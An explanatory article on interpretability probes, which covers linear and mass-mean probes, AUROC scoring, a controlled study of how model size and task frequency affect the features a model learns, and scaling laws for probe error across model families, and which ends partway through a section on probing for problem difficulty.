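# What interpretability probes can and cannot show about features learned by larger neural models

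## Features, probes and the argument from model size

An interpretability probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal state. For example, a probe might predict whether a sentence that a language model has just read is grammatical or true. Researchers use probes to study what networks learn. AI companies also use them as monitors, since they add almost no computation to running a model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call them a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. Probes often score better on larger models. It takes several further steps, each needing its own evidence, to conclude that larger models represent more of the features a task needs and perform the task better for that reason.

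### Activations, width and depth

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The text passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The length of this list is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B has a width of 3,584 and a depth of 28, so each token produces 100,352 numbers that a probe could read. Activations change with every input, while the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same once training ends. "Model size" means the number of parameters, about seven billion for Qwen2.5-7B, and it usually grows together with width and depth.

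Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to the list it receives instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum after the attention term, which brings in information from other tokens. The last term (a "multi-layer perceptron") transforms each token's list separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and most probes of language models take it as input. Because layers add to the stream, information from an early layer can still be present many layers later, even if no later layer uses it.

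### Features as directions

"Feature" has no settled meaning in this field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several meanings, including a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit inside the network. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to affect what the model does. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use the word more broadly, for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. The broad sense suits a discussion of probes better because it leaves open whether the model uses the feature. Here, a feature is a property of the input or the computation that activations may carry. A task feature is one that a given way of solving a task depends on. For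 example, a model that compares numbers by placing them in order depends on a feature for each number's place in that order.

An activation with $d$ entries is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions in this space. In its strong form, every activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i,$$

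where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on input $x$. Multiplying the activation by a direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products then gives an approximate reading of the feature's strength. The weak form claims this only for some features. Lee and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with making the term popular: their searches turned up five papers that had used the phrase by the end of that year, and 612 by December 2025.

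The evidence that models represent features as directions is mixed. Lee and colleagues collect studies that found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the difference between male and female words such as "king" and "queen", and the latitude and longitude of places. They also collect counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and numbers in addition problems, which lie along a spiral. Even when a feature does have a direction, a researcher has to probe for the right property. In a network trained on records of Othello games, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues instead probed for which pieces belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

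Under a second hypothesis, superposition, models store more features than they have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so the directions of the extra features must overlap with others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Two rarely present features share a single number, which the first raises by 1 and the second lowers by 1. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both features, except on the rare inputs where both are present and cancel out. A linear readout cannot account for more than half of the variance of either feature. A low score from a linear probe therefore does not establish that a feature is absent.

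### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio introduced the name "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) for the linear classifiers they attached to the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers, which take a reading without influencing what they measure. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's critical survey of the method, traces the same idea in language research to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict linguistic properties from lists of numbers that represented words.

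Li and Kim (2026), for example, in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, asked whether activations separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Their typical dataset contains 2,000 sentences in pairs, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". They fed each sentence to a model and recorded the final-layer activation at the closing punctuation mark, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. This gave them one list of numbers per sentence, which they labeled 1 for grammatical or 0 for ungrammatical.

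Next, Li and Kim drew 1,600 sentences at random and fitted a probe to them, keeping the model's own parameters frozen. They then tested the probe on the 400 sentences it had not seen. If a probe can predict a property on held-out cases, the property is decodable from the activations. They repeated the procedure 100 times with fresh random draws. They also fitted probes to shuffled labels, a check related to the control tasks that measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They did this on 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

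There is more than one way to fit the probe. The most common is logistic regression, which learns one weight for each entry of the activation, plus a constant:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The weighted sum $w^\top h + b$ can be any number, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

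$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The sum penalises confident wrong predictions. The optional last term keeps the weights small, which matters when a probe has thousands of weights and few labels to learn them from. Wu and Wei tested two probes, and the simpler one has this form. It reads one layer at the last token, so on Qwen2.5-7B it has 3,584 weights. Their other probe reads every layer and has 100,352 weights.

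Li and Kim used a simpler method still, the mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had developed for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". It takes the average activation of each class and subtracts one from the other:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(\theta^\top h).$$

Suppose activations had only two entries. After centring the data, the grammatical sentences average $(1, 0.5)$ and the ungrammatical ones $(-1, -0.5)$. The direction $\theta$ would then be $(2, 1)$. A new sentence with activation $(0.5, -0.2)$ would score $2 \times 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Because this is above zero, the probe would call the sentence grammatical, with a probability of about 0.69.

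Marks and Tegmark preferred the difference of the means to logistic regression because the direction that classifies best may not be the one that best represents the feature. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as the statement's topic, lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the two classes, so it tilts its direction to cancel the interference from topic. The difference of the means still points along the truth direction, as long as topic varies independently of truth. The tilt helps classify more data of the same kind, so Marks and Tegmark also give a version of the probe that includes it, $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class means.

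### Scoring a probe

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, depends on the cut-off score that separates "yes" from "no". Many studies therefore report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cut-off. It equals the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. If two grammatical sentences score 0.9 and 0.4, and two ungrammatical ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the grammatical sentence scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

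Wu and Wei define probe error as

$$E = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}.$$

The error, 1 − AUROC, measures how far a probe is from a perfect score, and it makes improvements near that score easier to see. For example, a rise in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.975 halves the error, from 0.05 to 0.025.

### Finding directions without labels

A probe can find only what a researcher thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds directions first and a person or another model names them afterwards. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. An encoder turns each activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, one for each dictionary entry, and a decoder adds up the directions at those strengths to produce a reconstruction $\hat h$. In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2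 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second pushes most strengths to zero. To name an entry, someone looks at the inputs on which it is most active and describes what they have in common. Using this method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found an entry that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised its strength, the model's text turned towards the bridge. The designer chooses the size of the dictionary in advance, which complicates any attempt to count a model's features with this method.

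### The argument from model size

Alain and Bengio used probes to compare the layers of a single network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of a probe for the object in the picture fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block of layers. The argument from model size makes the same kind of comparison between networks. Marks and Tegmark conclude that language models represent the truth of factual statements linearly once they are large enough. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained models of several sizes and report that the larger ones "embed more task features in their representations". Carried all the way through to behaviour, the argument has five premises:

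1. Probes decode a property better from larger models.
2. Larger models therefore encode more of it.
3. The direction that the probe found carries that property, and not something that merely goes along with it.
4. The model uses what the direction carries.
5. This use shows in the model's behaviour.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a similar scale, from "some decoder can predict this feature" to "this account of the feature predicts what the network will do in new cases". They warn that a claim at one level does not necessarily imply the claim at the next, and the same is true here.

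The first premise is a measurement of the model and the probe together. With the same sentences and fitting method, the probe has a lower error on the larger model.

The second premise attributes the improvement to what the activations contain, which makes the claim about the model alone. "More" could mean that a larger model carries one feature more clearly or that it carries a greater number of features. A probe for grammaticality is relevant to the first meaning. The claim that larger models have "more features" usually has the second meaning, and supporting it requires probes for many properties or some way of counting features.

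The third premise is that the encoded property is grammaticality. Ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable, so a direction that separates Li and Kim's pairs might in principle track how likely a sentence is. The claim that the larger model encodes more about grammar therefore depends on this premise.

The fourth premise is about what the rest of the network does with the information, whereas the earlier premises concern only what is present at some layer. Belinkov treats this as a separate question, one that early work on probes largely took for granted. A model uses encoded information if altering that information would change the output in the way the information predicts. For example, shifting the activation from "ungrammatical" towards "grammatical" should make the model more likely to call the sentence acceptable. Researchers test the premise with interventions of this sort.

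The fifth premise is that, without any intervention, the larger model gives different and usually better answers because it encodes and uses more of the feature. For example, it writes "like" after "these dogs" more reliably, or makes fewer false statements. This is the step that connects a measurement inside the network to something a user would notice.

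## A controlled study in which larger models learned more task features

Researchers who compare probe scores across model sizes usually use models that others trained, so they cannot control how often the property they are probing for appeared in the training data. In a May 2026 study, Huang and colleagues trained their own models of different sizes, mixing two invented tasks into ordinary training text at chosen frequencies. They also developed a theory of why larger models should learn features that smaller ones don't. Their study is the most carefully controlled evidence for the claim that larger models represent more task features, but its support for that claim depends a good deal on how they measured the features.

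### Which features a small network leaves out

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Researchers can predict the loss fairly well from the number of parameters $S$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(S,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

More training data shrinks the last term towards zero but does not change the middle term. If the formula holds, a small model has a higher loss than a large one even after unlimited training, so it must predict some part of the data worse. Huang and colleagues offer this as motivation, not proof, because the formula may not hold at that extreme. The formula also does not show which part of the data the small model predicts worse.

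Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already proposed an answer in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They hypothesized that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, and that the network learns the most frequently used chunks first. They showed that if the frequencies of use follow a power law, the loss does too. Huang and colleagues rank features by frequency multiplied by strength, and add an account of how training produces the ranking.

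The study's theory is about a network simple enough to solve exactly, applied to a mixture of linear regression tasks. Task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, and its answers depend on its own set of directions in the input, which are its features. Feature $j$ of task $k$ has a strength $\lambda_{k,j}$, which is how much representing the feature reduces the network's loss on that task. The network compresses each input into $N$ numbers, where $N$ is its width. All the tasks share these numbers, and each has its own linear readout.

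Once the readouts are as good as they can be, the loss depends only on which $N$ directions the network keeps:

$$L_N(U) = \mathrm{Tr}(M) - \mathrm{Tr}(U^\top M U), \qquad M = \sum_k \pi_k C_k.$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions kept, and $C_k$ is a matrix that combines the features of task $k$ with their strengths. The first term is the total loss at stake, which is fixed, and the second is the part that the network avoids. By a standard result in linear algebra, $N$ directions at right angles to one another can capture at most the sum of the $N$ largest eigenvalues of $M$. Since the features of all the tasks are themselves at right angles, those eigenvalues are simply

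$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}.$$

Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility. They prove that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility.

Suppose there are two tasks, with frequencies 0.95 and 0.05, and that the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The network then adds features in this order as it gets wider:

| Width | Feature added | Utility |
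|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, feature 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, feature 2 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, feature 3 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, feature 4 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, feature 1 | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, feature 5 | 0.038 |

Up to width 4, the network learns nothing about the rare task. At width 5, its loss on that task drops by about 61%. It doesn't learn the task's second feature until width 10.

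A network of width 4 can represent the rare task's first feature, but it would have to give up a feature worth 0.059 for one worth 0.050, which would raise its overall loss. On this account, a small model lacks a feature because other features are a better use of its limited space, even though it could represent the missing one.

Huang and colleagues trained such networks on 32 tasks, and the results matched the theorem's prediction. In the simplest version, where each task had a single feature, a network needed a width of about $k$ to learn the $k$-th most frequent task. In another version, the rarer tasks were also more complex, with their strength spread over more features. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did. Even after a million training steps, ten times the usual number, narrow networks did no better than a constant guess on the tasks that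 did not fit.

### Forgetting between rare observations

The theorem describes the best network of a given width, but not how training finds it when a task makes up only 0.25% of the examples, as the rarest did in some of these runs. Huang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to interference. Each training example produces a gradient, which determines how to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on that example. Adjustments for common tasks can undo what the network has just learned about a rare one.

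They prove a limit on how strongly the common tasks can push:

$$\lVert G_F \rVert \le 2\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\delta_F}.$$

Here $G_F$ is the combined gradient of the common tasks, $\lambda_1$ is the largest utility among their features, and $\delta_F$ is the frequency-weighted loss remaining on those tasks. As the network learns the common tasks, $\delta_F$ shrinks and their gradient weakens. A wide network can learn them without using all its directions, so the remaining directions can be used for rare tasks. A narrow network never fully learns the common tasks, so their gradient persists.

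The extreme case is a network with one neuron and two tasks. The neuron points in some direction, and $\theta$ is the angle by which it tilts away from the common task and towards the rare one. An example of the rare task increases the tilt. Each example of the common task then multiplies a small tilt by about $1-2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, so after $G$ common examples

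$$\theta_G \approx (1-2\eta)^G\,\theta_0.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, about 13% of the tilt remains after 100 common examples, and practically none after 1,000. By the next rare example, the neuron is almost back where it started.

This suggests that the spacing of rare examples should matter as well as their number. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps at a time, then put enough examples into one batch to keep the task's overall frequency the same. In narrow networks, the rare task's features appeared after each such batch and decayed to almost nothing before the next. Wide networks kept part of what they had learned and added to it. Longer gaps harmed networks of every width somewhat, but harmed narrow ones far more.

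The experimenters had chosen the features themselves, so they could calculate exactly how much of each task lay within the network's $N$ directions without using a probe. This calculation is not possible for language models, because researchers do not choose their features.

### Two invented tasks in ordinary training text

For the language-model experiments, Huang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They used the architecture of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The width ranged from 64 in the smallest model to 4,096 in the largest. The smallest had 8 layers and the others had 16, so the four larger sizes differed in width but not depth. The training text came from Dolma, a large public corpus, and the longest runs covered 210 billion tokens.

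Both tasks use 100 tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary, each with a secret value from 0 to 99. An example consists of two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the ordering task, two other tokens stand for "true" and "false", and the answer is "true" if the first value is smaller than the second. In one example, "address analyze pony", the token "pony" means true. In the addition task, the answer is the token whose value is the sum of the two values, starting again from 0 after 99, so 70 and 45 give 15.

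Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, half available for training and half reserved for testing. The test pairs showed whether a model had worked out the hidden values or merely memorised its training pairs. The experimenters placed each example at the start of a training sequence and varied how often examples appeared, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

Invented tasks let researchers study a feature that doesn't correlate with anything in ordinary text, such as a random order of 100 unrelated words. If a model's activations contain that order, the model learned it from the injected examples. By contrast, grammaticality is hard to separate from probability.

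### What the models learned to do

The larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than the smaller ones did. Huang and colleagues plot training loss and test accuracy on grids of model size against task frequency. Almost all the successful runs are those of larger models at higher frequencies, according to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones*. On the addition task, only larger models that were trained on the task often enough went through "grokking", in which a model first memorises its training examples and much later starts to solve new ones.

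A larger model generally predicts everything better, so its success on a rare task might just reflect more effective training. Huang and colleagues therefore compared models at the point where they predicted ordinary text equally well. With 10 to 100 ordering examples per batch, models compared this way did about equally well on the task, whatever their size, though the larger ones needed less data to get there. With only one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, while the larger ones continued to improve. The larger models also had a lower task loss for the same amount of computation.

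Longer gaps between ordering examples also left the models with a higher loss on the task, even though the total number of examples stayed the same. The experimenters delivered the examples in clusters of up to 100 every 100 batches.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, had found that learning facts similarly depended on model size and frequency. They mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models below a certain size could complete almost none of the facts, but accuracy climbed quickly past 60% above that threshold. The threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the mixture. In a mixture that was 20% biographies, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

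Gu and colleagues explain this much as the theory of utility would. In their account, a model with limited capacity acts as if it were solving a knapsack problem, giving each unit of capacity to whichever data reduces its loss most. They examined only the models' outputs, so their results support the idea that kinds of data compete but don't show what the models represented. The two studies agree on the behaviour, which is the best-established part of the case.

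### Interference in the language models

Huang and colleagues tested whether forgetting could explain the failures by examining gradients in three of their models while injecting 100 ordering examples every 100 batches. They analyzed only neurons in the first layer, where the task had its strongest effect. For these neurons, they calculated the direction of adjustment that would most help with the ordering task. They then measured how closely each batch's actual gradient matched that direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

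On batches that contained the task, the gradient's similarity to the task direction was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, it varied widely from batch to batch, whether or not the task was present. Much of this variation came from the ordinary text, whose gradient alone had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09, compared with almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model.

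These figures fit the theory only loosely. Two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a neuron in a wider model has more weights, so chance alone would make ordinary text interfere less with the task in the larger model. This is arguably part of the theory, which attributes the advantage of large models to extra room. But according to the theory, the push from common tasks also weakens as the model masters them. Cosine similarity cannot confirm this because it ignores the strength of a push.

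### How the study measured task features

Huang and colleagues had to identify the task features before they could compare them across models, and they used a different method for each of the two tasks.

For the ordering task, the relevant feature is a token's place in the hidden order. The researchers looked for it with distributed alignment search, a method for finding a part of the activation that changes the answer predictably when swapped between inputs. They found a single direction in the first layer. When they swapped the value along this direction, the model gave the answer matching the new value 96% of the time. This is good evidence that a model that has learned the task uses the order to solve it.

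They did not repeat this search in every model. They scored the feature across sizes and frequencies with a kind of probe, a linear regression on the top 50 principal components of the activations (the 50 directions along which the activations vary most).

Huang and colleagues do not report testing this regression on tokens left out of the fit. Appendix B.4, on locating and measuring the features, covers the alignment search and the measure for addition but not the regression. Testing on left-out tokens matters because there are only 100 tokens to order, and a regression with 50 inputs can account for about half of the variance in 100 random values by chance.

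Every model's regression had the same number of inputs, so chance should raise all the scores by a similar amount and should not by itself produce the trend with size. Using 50 components may even put the larger models at a disadvantage. Those components cover most of the smallest model's 64 dimensions but little more than 1% of the largest model's 4,096, so a faint ordering feature could more easily fall outside them in the largest model. Still, without a test on held-out tokens, it is hard to judge how much of the order any one model contains.

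For addition, they relied on a 2022 finding by Nanda, Chan and colleagues that small networks which master the task place numbers on circles. On the simplest circle, the number $n$ sits at an angle of $3.6n$ degrees, and adding numbers means adding angles. For example, 70 sits at 252° and 45 at 162°. These angles add up to 414°, or 54° past a full turn, which is the angle for 15. A network can use several circles at once, with the numbers going round each at a different speed. Each speed corresponds to a Fourier mode, a wave with a given number of cycles between 0 and 99.

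The study counted these waves. At each layer, Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over all pairs with the same answer, which gave 100 averages. They then calculated $q_k^{(\ell)}$, the share of the variation among the averages at layer $\ell$ that follows a wave with $k$ cycles. If the variation were spread evenly, each wave would have a share of 2/99, or about 2%. They counted a wave as present if its share was more than twice that, and added up the counts from all the layers:

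$$\text{number of features} = \sum_{\ell} \#\Big\{k : q_k^{(\ell)} > \tfrac{4}{99}\Big\}.$$

This total counts a wave once for every layer in which it appears, rather than counting distinct features, so a wave that persists through 16 layers adds 16. The smallest model's total is low partly because it has half as many layers as the others. The total also depends on how evenly each layer's variation is spread across waves. A layer that spreads its variation evenly over twenty waves adds twenty, while one that concentrates it in five strong waves adds five, but the first is not necessarily better at addition.

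By these measures, larger models and models that saw the tasks more often had more of the task features. For ordering, "more" means that a single feature is easier to read from the activations, while for addition it means that more waves pass a threshold at more layers.

### What a low score can mean

The experimenters first located the features in models that had clearly learned the tasks, then looked for the same features in all the others. A small model that approached a task differently would therefore score as lacking the features. For instance, it might have memorised many of its training pairs, or stored a rough order along a curve that a linear regression could not detect. The smaller models did poorly on the test pairs, so they probably had not found another complete solution, but they may well have had partial ones. The study establishes that larger models have more of the features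 of one particular solution, the one that successful models use, but not that they have more features in general.

Huang and colleagues found that, across models and stages of training, the presence of task features was "highly correlated" with test accuracy. For ordering, the swapping experiment also shows that the feature affects the answers of a model that has learned the task. They did not report inserting the feature into a smaller model to see whether that model would then succeed, and for addition they reported no intervention on the waves. Some of the correlation for addition is built into the measure, because activations averaged by answer can follow a regular wave only if the model has at least begun to combine the two numbers, which is most of the task.

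They also write that larger models learn the features "faster", which is a weaker claim than that smaller models never learn them. When ordering examples were fairly frequent, models of every size followed the same course at different speeds, so a comparison partway through training would find more of the feature in the larger model even if the smaller one would later catch up. The evidence for the stronger claim comes from the runs with rare examples, where the smaller models stopped improving.

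Huang and colleagues describe their language-model experiments as supporting evidence, not a complete account of why size helps. Larger models can also express more functions and learn more from each example, and both probably contribute. The researchers did not test models with more than about 4 billion parameters, models trained for much longer than usual, or tasks at extreme frequencies. In the language models, they varied only how often a task appeared, because they had no good way to define the complexity of a natural task. The evidence on complexity therefore comes mainly from the small regression networks.

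Their results also complicate comparisons between public models. Whether a model had a feature depended on both its size and how often the task appeared in its training data, and Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a task may be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model. If two public models differ in both size and training data, either difference could explain a better probe score on the larger one.

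## How probe accuracy changes with model size

The argument's first premise is that probes decode a property better from larger models. Most of the evidence for this comes from public models. Larger models usually give better probe scores, but the improvement varies widely, and for several properties a model's family or training matters at least as much as its size.

### A power law for probe error

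In October 2026, Wu and Wei published the most extensive of these comparisons. They probed 20 base models, which have not been further trained as assistants, from five families: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma-4, Mistral's Ministral-3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo-3. The six tasks included judging whether a factual statement is true and whether a request is harmful. For each task and model, they trained probes on ten training set sizes, from 32 to a million labels, and tested them on 36,000 other examples.

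They built their own datasets because many public ones were too easy. On 7 of the 14 public safety datasets they examined most closely, a probe of Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with only 32 labels, which leaves a larger model little room to do better. The new datasets pair texts that differ only in the words that decide the label.

With a million labels and the probe that reads every layer, the error on truth judgement fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion. When both size and error are on logarithmic scales, the seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to a straight line. This means that the error follows a power law:

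$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}, \qquad \log E = \log A - \alpha \log N.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $A$ is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and $\alpha$ is the steepness of the line. The best fit has $A = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.22$, so each doubling of size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or about 0.86. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an error of about 0.058, close to the measured 0.056. The errors of all seven models are within 0.012 of the line.

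Wu and Wei also tried formulas with a floor, a level of error that would remain however large the model became. The best-fitting floor was zero on five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 on the sixth. The improvement therefore shows no sign of leveling off in Qwen2.5 models up to 72 billion parameters.

The slope differs a good deal between families. The table gives the results for truth judgement, with a last column calculated from $\alpha$:

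| Family | Models | Largest size ÷ smallest | $\alpha$ | Effect of doubling size on error | Increase in size needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.405 | × 0.76 | 6 times |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.335 | × 0.79 | 8 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.216 | × 0.86 | 25 times |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.174 | × 0.89 | 54 times |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.104 | × 0.93 | almost 800 times |

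The last column is an extrapolation for Gemma-4, OLMo-3 and Ministral-3, whose models do not span that large a difference in size. The low slopes of OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are also uncertain. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to short stretches of the Qwen2.5 series, some stretches gave slopes just as low. Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 had steeper slopes than any Qwen2.5 stretch of similar range, so those differences are probably real.

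$\alpha$ varies about as much between tasks as between model families. Within Qwen2.5, it was 0.41 for both harmful requests and sycophancy, about 0.2 for truth, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and 0.16 for whether content violates a given policy. Error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and family, but sometimes only slightly for policy violations. In Gemma-4, $\alpha$ for that task was 0.04, which means 7% lower error in a model six times as large. Wu and Wei suspect that the policy labels are noisier than the others. Noisier labels could lower $\alpha$, because even a probe that read the activations perfectly could not predict labeling mistakes.

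Comparisons between neighbouring sizes are much less regular than the overall trend. Across the six pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, the slope for truth judgement ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and in one pair the larger model had the higher error. Every run of three or more neighbouring sizes had a positive slope, but the slope stabilised only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. A study that compares just two sizes could therefore find a steep improvement, or none, largely by chance.

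### Predicting the next larger model

Wu and Wei also tested the law on models left out of the fit. They fitted it to at least three of the smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. Three families had enough sizes for this test, which gave 72 predictions across the tasks and probes. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit, the trend someone might draw by eye, came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

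Neighbouring model sizes often have similar errors, so a forecast of no change is also a strong baseline. Wu and Wei counted how often each method came within 25% of the measured error. The law did so in 72% of cases and the no-change forecast in 49%. The difference is 24 points (95% interval 8 to 39), so the law is better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

The law's advantage over the no-change forecast is clearer when the model being predicted is much larger than those used to fit the law. Wu and Wei fitted the law to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, which have up to 3 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the law and the no-change forecast each came within 0.02 of the measured value in 64% of cases. For the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models together, the law came that close in 68% of cases and the no-change forecast in 23%.

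This is good evidence that probe error usually declines predictably as models within a family get larger. But researchers have to fit the law separately for each family, task and probe, so it does not give a general rate at which larger models become easier to probe.

### Place, grammar and difficulty

Researchers noticed the trend years before anyone fitted a law to it. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) reported that, among models that don't generate text word by word, larger ones encoded more geographic information. It also found that modern models did not encode much more of it than Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers.

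In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures and artworks, as well as news headlines. They then fitted linear regressions on the activation at the last token to predict the latitude and longitude of each place and a date for each of the other items. Their main score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, measured on held-out items.

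The score rose with model size on all six datasets. From the smallest model to the largest, it went from 0.88 to 0.91 for places around the world, from 0.56 to 0.75 for the dates of headlines, and from 0.22 to 0.36 for places in New York City, most of them obscure. Results for places around the world did not improve on a second measure. For each place, Gurnee and Tegmark calculated the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location than it put the place itself. This share averaged 7.1% in the smallest model, 6.8% in the middle one and 7.1% in the largest. Results for New York and for the dates of artworks did improve on this measure, so probe results improved with size more consistently for some properties than for others.

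For grammar, Li and Kim found a strong but uneven trend with model size across 25 models. In one experiment, they fitted a probe to example sentences from linguistics publications and tested it on 67 datasets, each covering one grammatical contrast. They counted the probe as successful on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets in Pythia-14m, the smallest model, 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, the largest, and at least 40.3% in every other model.

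A probe can count as successful here with fairly low accuracy. In the five models with the strongest grammaticality signals, successful English probes were right only about 67% of the time on average. Because a small gain in accuracy can turn a failure into a success, the rise in the success rate from 13.4% to 94.0% makes the difference between the models look larger than a comparison of their accuracy would.

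In a second experiment, Li and Kim fitted probes to one dataset at a time and tested them on 40 datasets. Model size explained 59% of the variation between models in how often probes at the end of the sentence succeeded. These probes succeeded most often on Llama-3.1-8B, at 94.4%, ahead of three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

Li and Kim probed only the final layer, which may have put the small models at a disadvantage. Wu and Wei found that the final layer was never the best one for truth judgement, and that using it instead of the best layer raised the error more in small models. The increase was 0.084 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but only 0.018 in the largest. If the same is true of grammaticality, part of the trend comes from the choice of layer.

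Li and Kim's probe also missed distinctions that small models made in their own predictions. For each pair of sentences, they checked whether the probe scored the grammatical one higher and whether the model gave it a higher probability. The probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below to 6.9 points above that of the model's probabilities, and it tended to compare worse in smaller models (the difference had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of model size). A low probe score therefore does not show that a small model fails to distinguish the sentences.

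The trend is much weaker for problem difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) probed 60 models for difficulty ratings of three kinds of problem. The ratings were based on how well people had done on competition mathematics and programming contests, and how well language models had done on grade-school mathematics. They scored the probes with Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 if a probe ranks the problems in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

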